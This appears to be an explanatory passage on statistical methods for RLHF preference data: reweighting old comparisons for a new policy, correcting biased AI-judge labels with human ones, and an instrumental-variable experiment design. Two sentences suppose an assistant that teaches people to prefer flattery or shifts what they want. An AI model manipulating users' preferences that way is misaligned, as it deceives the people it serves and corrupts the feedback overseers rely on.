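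*CleanRM* (2026) considers likes and clicks whose error rates vary from answer to answer. Because these rates generally cannot be identified from the noisy feedback alone, it assumes access to a few clean labels. In the example, a developer could get such labels by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer. If 60% did, then q must be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The sample has to include people who would not normally respond, or it would repeat the original selection problem.

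### Reweighting old comparisons for a new policy

A reward model fitted to the initial policy's answers may be inaccurate on the answers that the policy writes later. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit it to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the new policy is more likely to write. For two answers a and b, the weight is

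π(a)·π(b) / (π₀(a)·π₀(b)),

where π is the new policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the data. The judge's choice probabilities cancel out of this formula because Ackermann and colleagues assume that people would judge a given pair in the same way under either policy. If the new policy has changed what people want, the probabilities do not cancel, and the old labels describe the old preferences.

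Large weights make estimates less precise. Suppose that 90 of 100 old answers are short and ten are long, while the new policy writes 10% short answers and 90% long ones. Each short answer gets a weight of 1/9 and each long one a weight of 9. The ten long answers then carry 90% of the total weight, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted answers. For comparisons, the two answers' weights multiply, which reduces precision further.

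Language models give every possible text some positive probability, so the weights always exist in theory. But if the initial policy writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, a dataset of a few thousand comparisons will probably contain no examples of it to reweight.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarization, using a larger reward model as the judge. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with their method. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the result, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

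The weights may account for only a small part of this gain. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the policy training penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of its original one. In single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement appeared without reweighting, and differences between runs could explain some of the rest.

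Gauthier and colleagues describe this weighting as complementary to their own method, foresighted training. The weighting adapts the reward model to answers that the policy already writes, whereas foresighted training accounts for how those answers will change the next reward model.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Human labels are expensive, so developers often let another AI model judge most pairs of responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a smaller set of human labels to estimate and subtract the AI judge's errors.

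Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs drawn the same way, it again prefers the longer answer 70% of the time, but people prefer it only 55% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the AI's 70% on the larger set gives an estimate of 55% for people. The human labels alone would give the same estimate, but combining them with the AI's labels can make it more precise. If the AI and the people disagree on 17% of pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points with both sets of labels and 1.6 with the human labels alone.

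Xia and colleagues apply this idea to DPO's penalty for fitting the labels badly:

corrected penalty = average penalty with AI labels − weighted average of (penalty with AI label − penalty with human label).

The second average uses only pairs that have both labels. If a different policy wrote those pairs, each pair gets a weight like the one Ackermann and colleagues use, so the correction again requires the two policies' answers to overlap.

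In three of their tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In the fourth, a weak AI model supplied the cheap labels and a stronger one stood in for people. The win rates are comparable within each row but not between rows:

| Test | Mixed labels without correction | Mixed labels with correction | Correct labels for every pair |
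|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Random flips move every preference towards 50% without reversing it, so the first three tests provide little evidence about a judge with a systematic bias, such as favouring longer answers. The fourth test is closer to that problem, and the correction closed about 60% of the gap there.

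None of the tests included a policy trained only on the correct 20% of labels. That comparison matters because a poor AI judge can add more noise than information. For a simple average like the one above, a judge that is wrong on a random 40% of pairs would make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. In the paper's theory, a second method improves on human labels alone, but only if the AI judge's preference probabilities are accurate enough.

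The correction also treats the human labels as the truth. If an assistant has taught people to prefer flattery, correcting an AI judge's labels will bring those labels closer to that preference.

### An experiment to test an instrument

Published research seems to contain almost no direct uses of instruments in RLHF. The template proposal is a rare exception, but it does not include a test. The accompanying simulation of reward models uses a different method, which removes from the data whatever length can predict, so it cannot show whether judges care about length.

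Related fields have developed instrument-based methods further. The survey *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) describes several reinforcement learning methods that use instruments when the learner cannot observe everything that affects both actions and rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) develops one for learning from existing records, where hidden factors would otherwise make the effects of actions unidentifiable. These methods use rewards that the system observes, whereas preference learning has to fit a reward model to people's choices.

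A test on preference data could use the earlier example of technical language:

1. Recruit people who have not used the assistant, and give them a short test of expertise. Keep the results out of the main analysis.
2. When each person asks a first question, toss a coin to decide whether the new model should write more or less technically. Record the coin toss and the model's full input.
3. Ask everyone to compare the result with the old model's answer, in random order. Collecting a label from every participant prevents selective rating.
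4. Ask a separate random group to compare paired edits that differ only in technical language. This provides a benchmark for the true weight.
5. Estimate the weight in three ways: with an ordinary fit, with a control function, and with a fit that includes the expertise scores.

With the numbers in the example, the ordinary fit should give 1.5 and the other two should be close to the benchmark of 1. If the control function estimate is not close to the benchmark, the instruction might have changed more than the language. Independent raters could check this by scoring the accuracy, length and completeness of the answers in each group.

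The experiment would need about 1,500 comparisons to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1. If the instruction changed the language only a tenth as much, the experiment would need more than 100,000. Developers could therefore test the instruction beforehand by generating answers both ways and measuring the difference in language, without asking anyone to judge the answers.
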